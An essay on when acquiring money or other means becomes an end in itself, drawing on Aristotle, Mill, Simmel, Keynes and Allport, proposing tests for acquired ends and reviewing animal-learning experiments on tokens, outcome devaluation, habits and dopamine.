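# When Acquisition Becomes an End in Itself: Evidence from People and Organizations

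## What does it mean for a means to become an end, and how could one tell?

People want money mostly for what it buys. They also want things like land, tools, stores of food and power over others mostly as means to something else. Yet some people keep acquiring after they have achieved or abandoned their original purpose. The miser is the classic example. Philosophers have discussed this pattern since antiquity. In the twentieth century, psychologists asked how motives change, economists asked why some rich and elderly people save so much, and sociologists worried about organizations whose funds and rules grow while they neglect their original task. In all these fields, researchers suspect that a means has become an end. But that phrase has several meanings, and much of the disagreement arises because writers use it differently.

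### Means, final ends and three outcomes

A *means* is something a person wants for what it leads to, while a *final end* is wanted for its own sake, whatever else it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* puts the distinction in causal terms. If someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, the desire and the belief together produce an instrumental desire to go to the bar. A chain of such desires must start somewhere, or it would be circular or go back forever. The desires it starts from are ultimate, meaning that no reasoning of this kind produces or sustains them.

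Whether something is wanted as a means or as an end depends on what sustains the desire now, not on what first produced it. The wish for money nearly always begins with a thought about what money will buy, so if origins counted, money could almost never be an end. When the bar on Main Street closes, the wish to go there should vanish along with the belief that supported it. If the wish survives, something else is sustaining it. The psychologist Gordon Allport made the same distinction in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), which describes a miser who goes on adding to a useless hoard. He called the tie between a mature motive and its origin "historical, not functional".

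Whether a person treats something as an end is also a separate question from where its goodness comes from. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people often conflate the distinction between ends and means with that between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. A miser can treat coins as a final end even if all their worth comes from elsewhere, though he may be mistaken about their value.

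Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year after tax, lives on $40,000 and saves $20,000 for a house. She starts at 30 and, leaving aside interest and inflation, has $200,000 at 40, when she buys the house outright. She keeps saving $20,000 a year, and by 60 she has another $400,000.

If she has come to want savings for their own sake, three different things could have happened to what she cared about before, such as a comfortable home and visits to her sister. Savings may be an *added end*, while she cares about the old ones as much as before. The old ones may have become *outweighed ends*, which she still values but regularly gives up for the sake of her savings. Or they may be *lost ends*, which she no longer values at all.

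She has stopped trying to get a house because she has one, but she may still value having it. If it burned down and she emptied the account to replace it, that would show she had kept her original purpose even while she had no need to act on it.

### Aristotle, Mill and Simmel on money

In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle distinguished two kinds of wealth-getting. The first is part of running a household. It supplies food and other stores, and it has a limit because this kind of wealth is a set of tools, and no craft needs endlessly many tools. The second grew out of coin and trade, aims at wealth itself, and has no limit. The distinction rests on a general principle that people seek an end without limit but need only as much of the means as the end requires. A physician, for example, seeks health without limit but needs only a limited amount of medicine to produce it.

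A saver with no stopping point may still want money only as a means, even though that principle suggests it has become the end. Aristotle gave two explanations for why people pile up money without limit. The first is that their desires are unlimited, so they want unlimited means of gratifying them. These people still want money for what it buys. The second is that household management and money-making both use money, so some people confuse the two and come to believe that the purpose of managing a household is to increase the hoard. Money has become an end only in the second case.

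Aristotle also noticed that some people turn every skill, including medicine and generalship, into a way of getting rich. A physician who comes to heal only for the fee no longer treats health as a final end, though his conduct may look the same as before.

The clearest early account of an added end comes from Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people want other things, such as money, for their own sake. In itself, he said, money is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but people associate it so closely with the things it buys that they come to want it directly. The desire to possess it is then often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. Mill concluded that the person now wants money as part of happiness, much as one wants music or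 health. He allowed that money may become a more important part of happiness than anything it was a means to, in which case the older ends would be outweighed but would not have to disappear.

G. E. Moore attacked this argument in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore objected that coins are not pieces of a feeling. He argued that calling a means to pleasure a part of pleasure erases the distinction between means and ends on which Mill's theory rests. Moore also accused Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable.

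The objection seems right against Mill's hedonism, but it doesn't refute the psychological observation. It does require a choice about what "end" means. If the saver loves the feeling that a large balance gives her, a strict hedonist will call the balance a means to that feeling. By that standard only pleasure could ever be an end, so money could never become one. It is more useful to ask whether her satisfaction depends on any use of the money, now or later. If merely having the money is enough, it counts as an end.

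The German sociologist Simmel took a darker view in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), but he began by observing that attention naturally settles on means, and that this is useful. A person who always kept the final purpose in mind would have less strength for the next step, so the best way to serve an end is often to treat the means as if it were the end. If he was right, forgetting the end is weak evidence that the means has replaced it. The woman may still be saving for her old reasons even if she never thinks about them.

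Simmel considered money the extreme case of a means becoming an end, because its value comes entirely from what it can be exchanged for. His pure miser forgoes every use of money and does not even imagine spending it. He enjoys the power stored in the hoard, which spending would destroy. Simmel thought that money, once it becomes an end, reduces wisdom, art and love to means rather than existing alongside them as another end. This claim is much stronger than Mill's and comes close to saying that the older ends are lost.

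Neither writer had evidence that could settle the difference. Mill appealed to self-observation, helped by the observation of others, and Simmel reasoned from types and anecdotes. One of Simmel's remarks points away from his conclusion. He explained the avarice of old age by saying that sensual enjoyment has by then lost its charm and ideals have lost their force, so only the power held in money remains. On that account, the older ends faded by themselves and money replaced them, so a miser may have lost every other end without avarice having destroyed any of them.

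### When continued saving is still a means

All this assumes that the woman wants her savings for their own sake, but many ordinary motives could also explain them. Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) lists eight motives for not spending income. Only the last, which he called avarice, comes close to the miser's motive.

The first possible motive is precaution, since the woman's $400,000 at age 60 would cover ten years of her present spending and she may live another thirty-five. She may also want to keep her options open, a motive Keynes called independence and described as enjoying the power to do things "without a clear idea or definite intention of specific action". She may mean to leave the money to somebody. Status is another possible motive. Although Lea and Webley insist in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) that wanting money is logically distinct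 from wanting what it buys, they count social display among money's uses as a tool. Or she may enjoy her work and have modest tastes, and so have $20,000 left over each year without trying to save it.

Independence and avarice are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Money is a means for her if she values open options because she might one day take one. But if she values the sense of being able to do anything, and would feel diminished by doing any particular thing, she is very close to Simmel's miser. Keynes defined avarice differently, as unreasonable "inhibitions against acts of expenditure as such". A person can have this dread of spending without taking any pleasure in the balance.

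Outward frugality is also a poor guide because it may reflect attachment to an object rather than to money. Simmel described people who give away a hundred marks without hesitation but part with a sheet of writing paper only after a struggle. Others call them misers, though they hardly think of the paper's price.

Another possibility is habit. Mill observed that people may go on willing from habit what they no longer desire. The woman's $20,000 may leave her account by a standing order that she set up at 30 and has forgotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports a common objection to equating desire with a mere tendency to act, which is that a person who tends to stutter does not thereby desire to stutter. On a more careful theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. By that test, if the bank cancels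 the standing order and she finds another way to put the money aside, she wants the savings. If she instead leaves the money in her current account until she spends it, the transfers served neither her original goal nor a new one.

### Four tests

Psychologists who study altruism have a similar problem, since a helper may want the other person's good or only her own comfort, and the help looks the same either way. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes experiments that varied whether helping was the most effective way to reach one goal or the other. Researchers can test acquisition the same way, by removing one of a thing's uses and seeing whether the person still pursues it.

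**Devaluation** tests whether the saver still wants money once it can buy nothing. Moore proposed a similar thought experiment about value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recounts his advice to ask which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Experimenters on animal learning run a practical version with food rewards. Suppose the central bank has voided an old series of banknotes, nobody will exchange them and no collector wants them. Someone offers the saver $500 in these notes for an hour's work that she would normally do for $30 in good money. If money is only a means for her, she will decline. If she accepts, and neither likes the work nor plans to show the notes off, she is doing $30 worth of work for the notes themselves.

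If she accepts the void notes once, she may be acting from habit or may not yet have taken in the news, so she would need to accept them again after trying and failing to spend them. A refusal is harder to interpret, because she may love the purchasing power that the notes have lost. Simmel's miser would refuse them too. So devaluation can reveal an attachment to the tokens, but it cannot rule out an attachment to wealth.

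One test is **satiation**, or whether she stops wanting more money once she has more than she can use. Suppose she inherits $2.6 million at 60, which brings her to $3 million. Living to 105 at $40,000 a year would take $1.8 million. If she also sets aside $500,000 for nursing care and $500,000 for her sister's children, she has $200,000 left and no plan for it. The test is whether she still gives up her Saturdays to earn another $5,000 a year.

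If a woman keeps working for more money than she can use, and does not enjoy the work, ordinary precaution no longer explains it. But it is unclear who should decide how much she can use. She may want more because she fears a currency collapse or hopes to put her name on a museum. If she wants status, she can use more money as long as somebody nearby has more, and Aristotle's person of unlimited desires never has more than they can use. It is a little more informative if she stops. A woman who stops working Saturdays as soon as her needs are covered is treating money largely as a means, though she might also want wealth for its own sake, but less than she wants a free weekend.

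The **last-period test** is whether she still holds on to her money when she can no longer use it later. She is now 90, with $300,000 and no surviving relatives. Her doctors give her two months, and whatever is left will go to the state. She would like a better room, which costs an extra $200 a night, or $12,000 for sixty nights. Paying for it would leave $288,000 that she can never spend. If she believes the doctors, wants the room and still refuses to pay, neither precaution nor a wish to keep her options open can explain her refusal.

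Real cases are harder to interpret. People rarely know when they will die, and most have someone to leave money to. Simmel discounted the wish to leave money to heirs as an explanation because misers grow less willing to part with their treasures as they age, but a person afraid of outliving her savings would cling to them in the same way. People can also keep saving out of habit until they die. And a large sum left at death isn't evidence that money had become an end if there was nothing more the person wished to buy.

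The **trade-off** test measures how much of her older ends she gives up. Devaluation, satiation and the last period help show whether she wants money for itself, but not whether she still cares about anything else. Finding that out requires looking at what she will pay for other things. The woman of 60 in the earlier example, before any inheritance, has $400,000 in the bank. Her roof leaks, and a builder asks $8,000 to fix it.

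Suppose she pays, but skips a $60 dinner that she would have mildly enjoyed. If she does want the savings for themselves, they look like an added end. Suppose instead that she refuses to have the roof mended for $8,000, or even for $2,000, and puts a bucket under the leak, but accepts at once when a nephew offers to mend it for nothing. Then the house still matters to her. If she also visits her sister when someone else pays the fare but otherwise stays at home, the house and the visits are both outweighed ends. There is any sign of a lost end only if she won't bother to let the nephew in, even though it would take no money or effort. She might refuse an expensive repair in either case, so it takes a free offer to distinguish an outweighed end from a lost one.

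This test measures how much the money matters to someone, but not why. A woman terrified of the cost of a nursing home might also refuse the builder, even if she had no love of money. To rule that out, one would have to repeat the offer after the inheritance, when she would have less reason to be afraid.

Her bank statements show deposits of $20,000 a year both before and after the house. She may be cautious and still treat money as a means, or savings may have become an end that joined, outweighed or replaced her older ones. The statements fit both explanations equally well. To show that she lost an end, one would have to find something she used to value and now turns down even when it is free. To blame saving for the loss, one would also have to show that the old end did not fade with age, as Simmel thought ends do.

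## Did Allport show that motives outlive the needs that created them?

Allport argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue independently of it, which he called *functional autonomy*. Unlike Mill and Simmel, he tried to support his view with experiments. He made it plausible, but much of his evidence shows only that a habit can last for a while after its original reward or cause has gone. He was also unclear about what happens to the earlier motive.

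### Instincts, mechanisms and drives

Allport argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a short list of inborn ones. Freud traced a vast range of interests to a single sexual instinct. William McDougall allowed more instincts but held that they alone supply the energy for everything people do. In his scheme, a collector of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist and a mother all draw on the parental instinct. Allport thought this made very different people look alike. He compared a mature motive to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

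Part of the idea came from Robert Woodworth's *Dynamic Psychology* (1918), which distinguishes *mechanisms* (how a person does something) from *drives* (what induces the person to do it). How a baseball pitcher aims is a question of mechanism, while why he plays and why he tries harder against one batter than another are questions of drive. Woodworth argued that a mechanism can become a drive. A man may enter a line of business purely for the money, but as he masters its problems he becomes interested in them, and that interest motivates his daily work. Even moving a heavy stone becomes a contest with the stone, whatever the practical reason for moving it.

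Woodworth wrote that hunger, fear and sex "continue in force" alongside the new drives, so he was describing added ends. Allport often went further and, if we take him literally, described lost ends. He wrote that people abandon earlier purposes in favour of later ones, and that a student who comes to love a compulsory subject has entirely lost the motives that first led him to it. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) also summarize his theory as one in which new motives replace older ones.

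### Sailors, misers and mothers

Allport began with everyday cases. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still craves it after becoming a wealthy banker. A musician who once practised because somebody had insulted his playing now loves his instrument more than anything. A miser who learned thrift in hard times grows more miserly with age, long after the hardship is over. A businessman who has been secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans.

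Allport's examples are types rather than case histories, and he qualified much of what he wrote about their pasts with "may" and "perhaps". The sailor might have gone to sea because he already loved it, in which case a means did not become an end. Allport also chose people who still felt drawn to their old pursuits. Presumably many sailors are glad to retire ashore, and he did not ask how they differ from the banker.

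Even if we accept the stories, they rarely show that someone has lost an earlier end. Allport said the original motive of the sailor who became a banker "is destroyed", but the man still wants to eat and has found a better way to pay for his food. His craving for the sea is an added end. The businessman gives up health and security that he presumably still values, so his older ends seem to have been outweighed.

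The process that produces a miser might also produce parental love and good craftsmanship. Allport described a young mother who does not want her baby and looks after it only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. Through caring for the child she comes to love it, and she stands by him even after her original reasons are gone. He becomes a criminal and drains her money, the neighbours blame her for indulging him, and the law no longer obliges her to care for him. Similarly, a good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money and wins no praise. Allport thought that children start out completely selfish and would stay that way if their motives could not change like this.

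The mother is Allport's best example, because he removed her original reasons for looking after the baby and asked whether she would still want to. But she is hypothetical, and McDougall could have answered that looking after the baby awakened a parental instinct she had all along.

### Rats and unfinished tasks

Allport turned to experiments for sharper evidence. In work he cited by J. D. Dodson, rats would learn a habit only when they were hungry but often kept performing it after eating their fill. In another experiment, rats trained to take a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a short, easy one. Willard Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears to make them scratch and clean themselves, and repeated the treatment four days later. From then on, they made more cleaning movements than untreated rats. A month after the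 experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal.

The fed rats come closest to supporting Allport's claim, since they continued the behaviour after their hunger was gone. But they may have been acting from habit without wanting anything. Stronger evidence would be a fed rat learning something new, such as pressing a lever, just for the chance to perform the old routine. Allport reported no such test. The rats on the long path were still heading for the goal, so the path remained a means to it, though a poor one.

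Olson's rats do show that a response can outlast its cause by weeks, though Allport acknowledged that the experiment left open whether the habit was permanent. He also mentioned a mollusc that kept burrowing in time with the tides for several days in a laboratory that had none. A few days or weeks of persistence is weak evidence about the lifelong motives of the banker and the miser.

Research on interrupted tasks is more promising, because the participants do seem to want something. Allport cited findings that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones and return to them despite considerable opposition. He concluded that finishing the task had become a "quasi-need" with a force of its own, so there was no reason to explain it by rivalry or self-assertion.

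*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled past experiments and found no memory advantage for unfinished tasks, but did find a general tendency to resume them. The tendency to resume matters more for Allport's argument, because returning to a task is better evidence of wanting to finish it than remembering it is. It suggests that starting a task can create a small new goal. But Allport himself noted that such an urge is strongest just before the goal is reached and then subsides completely.

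Allport also noted that people tend to be interested in what they are good at, and took this to show that skills turn into interests. But the same correlation would appear if people practised what they already liked. More direct evidence comes from industry, where workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the faster pace after the incentives ended. They may just have got used to the pace, though, and Allport himself called it a habit.

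### McDougall's objection

McDougall asked why, if mechanisms can become drives, skills don't gain driving force as people perfect them. Adults walk, speak and dress with great skill, but nearly always for some reason other than exercising the skill. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he pointed out that on Woodworth's view, anyone who has learned the alphabet should tend to recite it. He thought of skills as machinery that stays idle until some impulse puts it to use. A man may go for decades without reciting nursery rhymes, then start again when he has children. McDougall admitted that he could not prove that no skill has driving power, but he put the burden of proof on his opponents.

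Allport accepted that the objection had some force, but replied that only unfinished skills are drives. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver feels a real urge to master the car. Once they have succeeded, walking and driving become ways of getting somewhere. Some interests last because nobody ever completes them. A scholar always has unsolved problems, and a craftsman's skill is never perfect.

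Allport presented this as a correction to Woodworth, but Woodworth had already said in 1918 that a mechanism is a drive only when it works fairly well and has not yet become automatic. The businessman in his example stays interested in the work only until it becomes routine. So McDougall's example of the alphabet refutes a stronger claim than the one Woodworth made.

The reply deals with walking and the alphabet, but it undermines some of Allport's own evidence. Olson's rats, which kept cleaning their ears, already knew how to do it, and the rats on the long path already knew the way. If automatic habits have no driving force, something else must explain why these habits persisted. Incompleteness also fails to explain Allport's example of the city-dweller who longs for his native hills, because the hills give him nothing to complete.

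McDougall argued more subtly that when a man panics at the sight of running water, the sight has become a new trigger for the fear system everyone has, and he has no separate store of fear attached to water. A shrinking bank balance might work the same way. If so, Allport was wrong to think that the acquired motive runs on its own energy. But a person could still want money for itself, wherever the energy comes from, so Allport could be wrong about instincts and still be right that a means can become an end.

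### Is a fortune ever finished?

Allport's reply also applies to wealth, though he did not make that connection. Nobody finishes getting rich the way a child finishes learning to walk, because any sum could be larger. If unfinished pursuits keep motivating people, the desire to accumulate wealth should be one of the most durable motives.

Woodworth and Allport's theory fits making money better than having it, because business presents problems to solve, like the absorbing work they described. Saving by standing order presents no such problems. On this theory, someone who saves $20,000 a year automatically should soon find it dull, while someone who buys, repairs and sells houses may be unable to stop.

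Even then, the neighbour may love the trade and not the money. Suppose she makes $50,000 a year from it, and someone offers her $60,000 a year to give it up and do nothing. If she mainly wants money, she should accept. If she refuses, the work, rather than the money, has probably become an end in itself. Simmel's miser, content just to hold his money, is much harder to explain as someone with an unfinished task.

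A saver can also set her own stopping point. Suppose she has $390,000 and decides to reach $400,000. If this works like an interrupted task, the pull should be strongest when she has a few hundred dollars to go and vanish when she gets there. If she then sets a new target of $500,000, the urge to finish the first task cannot explain why. Learning languages and collecting stamps are endless too, and most people feel no pull towards either. The lack of a natural stopping point therefore doesn't explain how a love of money starts, though it may help to explain why it lasts.

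### Two kinds of autonomy and a missing mechanism

In 1961 Allport distinguished two kinds of functional autonomy. In his half of *Personality*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Murray, he attributed the *perseverative* kind to feedback in the nervous system that keeps an activity going once it has started. He put the rats in this category, along with addictions and routines. The *propriate* kind depends on a person's self-image. "Proprium" was Allport's word for the self as one knows it, the part of experience that feels warm, central and important. One of his examples is a student who first wants the teacher's approval and ends up wanting knowledge. Another is conscience, which begins as a fear of punishment and becomes a sense of how one ought to live.

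Allport conceded a good deal by drawing this distinction, since the evidence from rats now supports only the simpler kind of autonomy. The evidence for propriate autonomy has to come from human lives, where it is hard to tell what sustains a motive. A woman who thinks of herself as prudent and self-made might keep saving because spending would feel out of character, or she might just be cautious. Allport admitted that one cannot always tell whether a motive has become autonomous or still rests on a drive or a childhood fixation. When Peter Bertocci criticized the theory in 1940, Allport answered that it is more reasonable to take a motive at face value until someone proves that an instinct underlies it. McDougall had put the burden of proof on those who deny the instinct, and neither rule establishes what sustains the motive.

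The standing criticism is that "functional autonomy" names a change without explaining how it happens. Allport wrote that motives change and grow because "it is the nature of man that they should do so", which would explain any change equally well. In 1937 he had fairly pointed out that nobody understood the physiology of drives and conditioning any better. Later work on learning offers some possible mechanisms, and Lea and Webley have since classed Allport with those who think money acts on people partly as a drug does. But Allport could not say which means will turn into ends, how long this takes, or whether anything can reverse it. Nor did he show that the sailor's love of the sea and the miser's love of his hoard have the same cause.

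## How can learning or evolution make an agent want a means for itself?

Allport could not explain how a motive becomes independent of its origins. Later research on learning, mostly in rats, offers at least one answer. A light or sound that regularly precedes food can become so attractive that a rat will work for it even after the food has started to make the rat sick. Economists and computer scientists have asked why natural selection would produce creatures that care about means at all, when only survival and offspring count. Neither line of research was designed to explain the love of money, and both fit it badly in places.

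### Working for poker chips

A *conditioned reinforcer* is a stimulus that rewards behaviour because it has regularly accompanied something already rewarding. In animal laboratories, the closest thing to wages is a token that an animal earns and later trades for food. John Wolfe tested such tokens with six young chimpanzees at Yale and published the results in 1936. *Payday for Primates* (*Natural History*, 1947) gives a lively account of the work.

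In Wolfe's experiment, chimpanzees learned to buy a grape by putting a white poker chip into a slot machine. Wolfe then gave them another machine that released a chip each time they lifted a heavy handle, and they worked as readily for chips as for grapes. Two of them, Moos and Bimba, kept working even when they could not spend their chips until the next day. In one ten-minute session, Moos lifted an eighteen-pound handle until he had earned 185 chips, brushing each one to the floor instead of taking time to pick it up.

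Moos probably still wanted the chips for what they bought, even though he looks like a miser. He nearly always lifted the handle at least 100 times when he started with no chips, but only 13 times when Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand. The chimpanzees also learned within days to ignore brass slugs that fitted the slot but bought nothing, and they would not work for them. In another of Wolfe's tests, which DeFulio (2014) describes, chimpanzees choosing between tokens for water and tokens for peanuts generally preferred whichever suited their current thirst or hunger.

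In 1937 John Cowles showed that chimpanzees would also learn new tasks for tokens that they could exchange only later, though food worked somewhat better. Neither he nor Wolfe showed that chimpanzees come to want a chip for itself. The chimpanzees had never been able to exchange the slugs for anything, so we can't tell from the slugs whether a chip would keep its appeal after it could no longer be exchanged.

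Later experiments suggest that conditioned reinforcers, such as a signal for food, can lose their appeal. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reports that they gradually stop motivating animals once they repeatedly appear without the reward, which psychologists call extinction. An animal's reaction to a signal for food can return after extinction, in a different cage or just after a delay, so the animal has evidently kept some of what it learned. Nobody has tested systematically whether its willingness to work for the signal returns in the same way.

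A few monkeys have behaved as if they cared about tokens more than food, but most likely they looked only at the number of tokens and could not combine it with their type. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, describe ten capuchins that chose between one token worth three pieces of food and up to five tokens worth one piece each. Two tended to take the larger number of tokens even when it bought less food. Four others, most likely looking only at type, made the opposite mistake and stuck with the more valuable token when five of the less valuable ones would have bought more.

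A capuchin named Trader is harder to explain. He swapped coloured chips for treats, but he also swapped them for bread he would not eat, and handed over yellow chips for nothing in return. He usually did this after eating plenty of his favourite food. The magazine guessed that he liked making a deal. If so, he resembled the neighbour who loves her work more than the money she makes from it, since he gave the chips away.

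### The raccoon that would not let go

The raccoon in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) seems much closer to Simmel's miser. The Brelands, who trained animals for fairs, shops and television commercials, wanted him to put coins in a metal box in return for food. He picked up his first coin easily but had great trouble letting go of it. He rubbed it against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds. When he had to deposit two coins for each reward, he rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, "in a most miserly fashion". The rubbing got worse over time although it earned him nothing, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

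They had similar trouble with pigs, which learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. After some weeks or months the pigs began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and not earn enough to eat that day.

The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. A raccoon rubs and washes its food, which may help it strip the shell from a crayfish, and a pig roots for food in the ground. After enough training, the animals began to treat the coins the same way.

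The coins seem more likely to have triggered the pigs' feeding behaviour than to have become an end in themselves. The pigs went hungry in order to play with coins, as if coins mattered more to them than food, but the Brelands found that making the animals hungrier only intensified the behaviour. If a pig had come to love coins for themselves, one would expect extreme hunger to turn its attention back to food. The raccoon, like a miser, failed to part with the two coins he was holding. But a miser also tries to get more, and the Brelands did not report whether the raccoon would work to get a coin or wanted more than those two.

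### When the reward goes bad

*Outcome devaluation*, in which experimenters make a reward worthless to an animal, is the laboratory counterpart of offering the saver void banknotes. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, used it to test whether rats want a conditioned reinforcer for itself. The rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off the sugar water. When the rats later got a lever that turned on the cue but delivered no sugar water, they still pressed it.

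Allport's evidence did not include this test. The rats learned a new action to get the cue, which they would have had no reason to do if they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar.

Burke, Franz and colleagues obtained the same result with eleven rats in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (2007). They paired a cue with flavoured pellets, then made some of the rats sick after eating the pellets until those rats refused them. They also removed the food cup from the cage. The rats still worked more for the cue than for a control cue, with no significant difference between the rats that refused the pellets and the others. With so few animals, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in the cue's appeal.

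The same researchers also produced a cue that signalled which flavour was coming without raising the rats' expectation of getting something good. Rats worked for that cue too. So a cue can attract an animal because it brings a particular food to mind, or because its appeal no longer depends on the food. An ordinary cue probably attracts in both ways, in which case the rat wants it partly as a means and partly as an end.

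Distance from the reward may also matter. Rigoli describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla in which animals learned that a light predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the light. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone, which had never come with food. The result may apply to money, since a bank balance is several steps away from anything a person eats or enjoys. But Rescorla measured the animals' reactions to the tone, and nobody has checked whether they would work to hear it after the food lost its value.

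The cue is an added end, in the sense used for the saver. The rats stopped wanting one kind of food because it had made them sick, not because of the cue, and they presumably still wanted other food. They had to press only a few times for a flash of light, so the results do not show whether a rat would give up a meal for it.

### Habits and the failure to produce them in people

Rats also keep working for worthless rewards out of habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard test, in which a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then devalues the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick, and returns the rat to the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food than for one they still want, which shows that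 they press to get the food. After extensive training, they keep pressing even when the food has been devalued, and psychologists call this a *habit*.

In a habitual rat, the sight of the lever triggers pressing. The rat need not want the pellets, or even want to press. A habit therefore differs from an acquired end, although both can persist after the reward is devalued. We can tell them apart by whether the animal finds another way to get the thing, as the rats did to get their cue.

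The evidence that repetition alone makes people insensitive to devaluation is thin. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

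de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show a similar effect of training, and failed each time. Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's task. In another, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some saw each signal twice during training and others saw it 33 times. The experimenters then visibly disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so that there was no longer any point in responding to the signal for that side. The students with more training were no more likely to press needlessly. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people per group, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect about half as large as Tricomi's.

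Four laboratories later ran a joint, preregistered experiment on the same question and also found no statistical evidence that more training made people's behaviour more habitual. Some researchers doubt that these tasks detect habits at all. In *Kicking the habit* (2018), alternative tests showed that participants whose behaviour looked habitual knew enough about the outcomes to have been acting on that knowledge.

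People do slip, though, particularly when their minds are busy. Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, gave half of their participants something to remember during the test. Those participants responded more often than the others to signals for outcomes that were no longer worth having. Remembering a few items is unlikely to have made them value the outcomes again, so they probably knew better and failed to stop themselves.

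These results don't show that people lack habits. Thirty-three presentations of a signal provide far less practice than thirty years of monthly saving, and volunteers in a laboratory probably pay closer attention than people at home. But these experiments have not yet proved that long practice makes people save regardless of the purpose.

### Values that go out of date

Many researchers explain the rats' attachment to a cue by supposing that the rats store its value. A *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good something is, which an agent uses without working out again what the thing leads to. If the food that a token buys becomes worthless, an agent that plans ahead would infer that the token is worthless too, while an agent relying on a cached value would still use the token's stored value.

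Suppose food is worth 1 and arrives one step after the token. If the agent discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.9, it learns that the token is worth 0.9. Now the food becomes worthless. Each time the agent exchanges a token, it moves its stored value part of the way towards what it actually received. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule is:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (0.9 × value of food − old value)

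The food is now worth 0, so each exchange cuts the stored value by 10%. It falls from 0.9 to 0.81 after one exchange, 0.73 after two and about 0.31 after ten. If an agent never exchanges its tokens, nothing corrects the stored value, and it stays at 0.9.

Now suppose that earning each token takes effort worth 0.5. An agent that spends each token right after earning it will stop after six disappointing exchanges, when the stored value has dropped to 0.48. An agent that hoards will keep earning tokens indefinitely, losing 0.5 each time.

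Something similar could happen to the woman with $20,000 to save each year. At 30, an extra thousand dollars brought her noticeably closer to buying a house. At 60, it might buy nothing she much wants, but if she relies on her old sense of what a thousand dollars is worth and rarely spends any, she may never find out. This would help explain why savers are more prone to the error than spenders. She could also correct it by thinking about what the money is for, which a rat presumably cannot do.

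Thinking alone may not always tell an animal that something has become less valuable to it. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. When the lever delivered no food, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. When it delivered food again, the full rats ate a little, found that it no longer appealed to them and soon stopped pressing. Rigoli takes this to mean that they had to learn by experience that food is worth less on a full stomach. They still pressed for the sake of the food but overestimated how much they would enjoy it.

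It is debatable whether a cached value makes the token an end. Rigoli argues that it does, because the agent then chooses the token for itself and not for its link with food. He considers the objection that a stored estimate is by definition not a basic reward, and answers that if people can acquire new ends at all, stored values must be able to turn into them. The agent does treat the token as an end when it chooses, because it isn't thinking about food. But when it trades the token and gets nothing, it lowers the token's value, and a true final end would not lose value for that reason. If the woman spent $5,000 on a holiday, enjoyed it less than expected and then cared less about saving, her love of money was an outdated estimate of its value, whereas if she cared as much as before, it was more than a stored estimate.

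Animals also don't rely on stored values alone. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* reports that the burst of the brain chemical dopamine that followed a food signal shrank immediately after the animals had eaten their fill. A purely stored value would have stayed high until the animals had encountered the signal and the unwanted food together several times. Some knowledge of the food's current value evidently reaches the system that responds to the signal.

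### Wanting without liking

Dopamine appears to affect how much an animal wants a reward more than how much it enjoys it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, destroyed up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains most involved in reward. These rats stop feeding themselves and will starve next to a full bowl. Yet when the experimenters put sugar on their tongues, the rats made the same facial movements of pleasure as healthy rats. They seemed to like the sugar as much as ever without wanting it. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine gives rewards and the cues that signal them *incentive salience*, a pull on attention and action that is separate from pleasure.

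They also proposed that the reverse happens in addiction, where repeated drug use makes the brain more sensitive to signals of the drug, so that the addict wants the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

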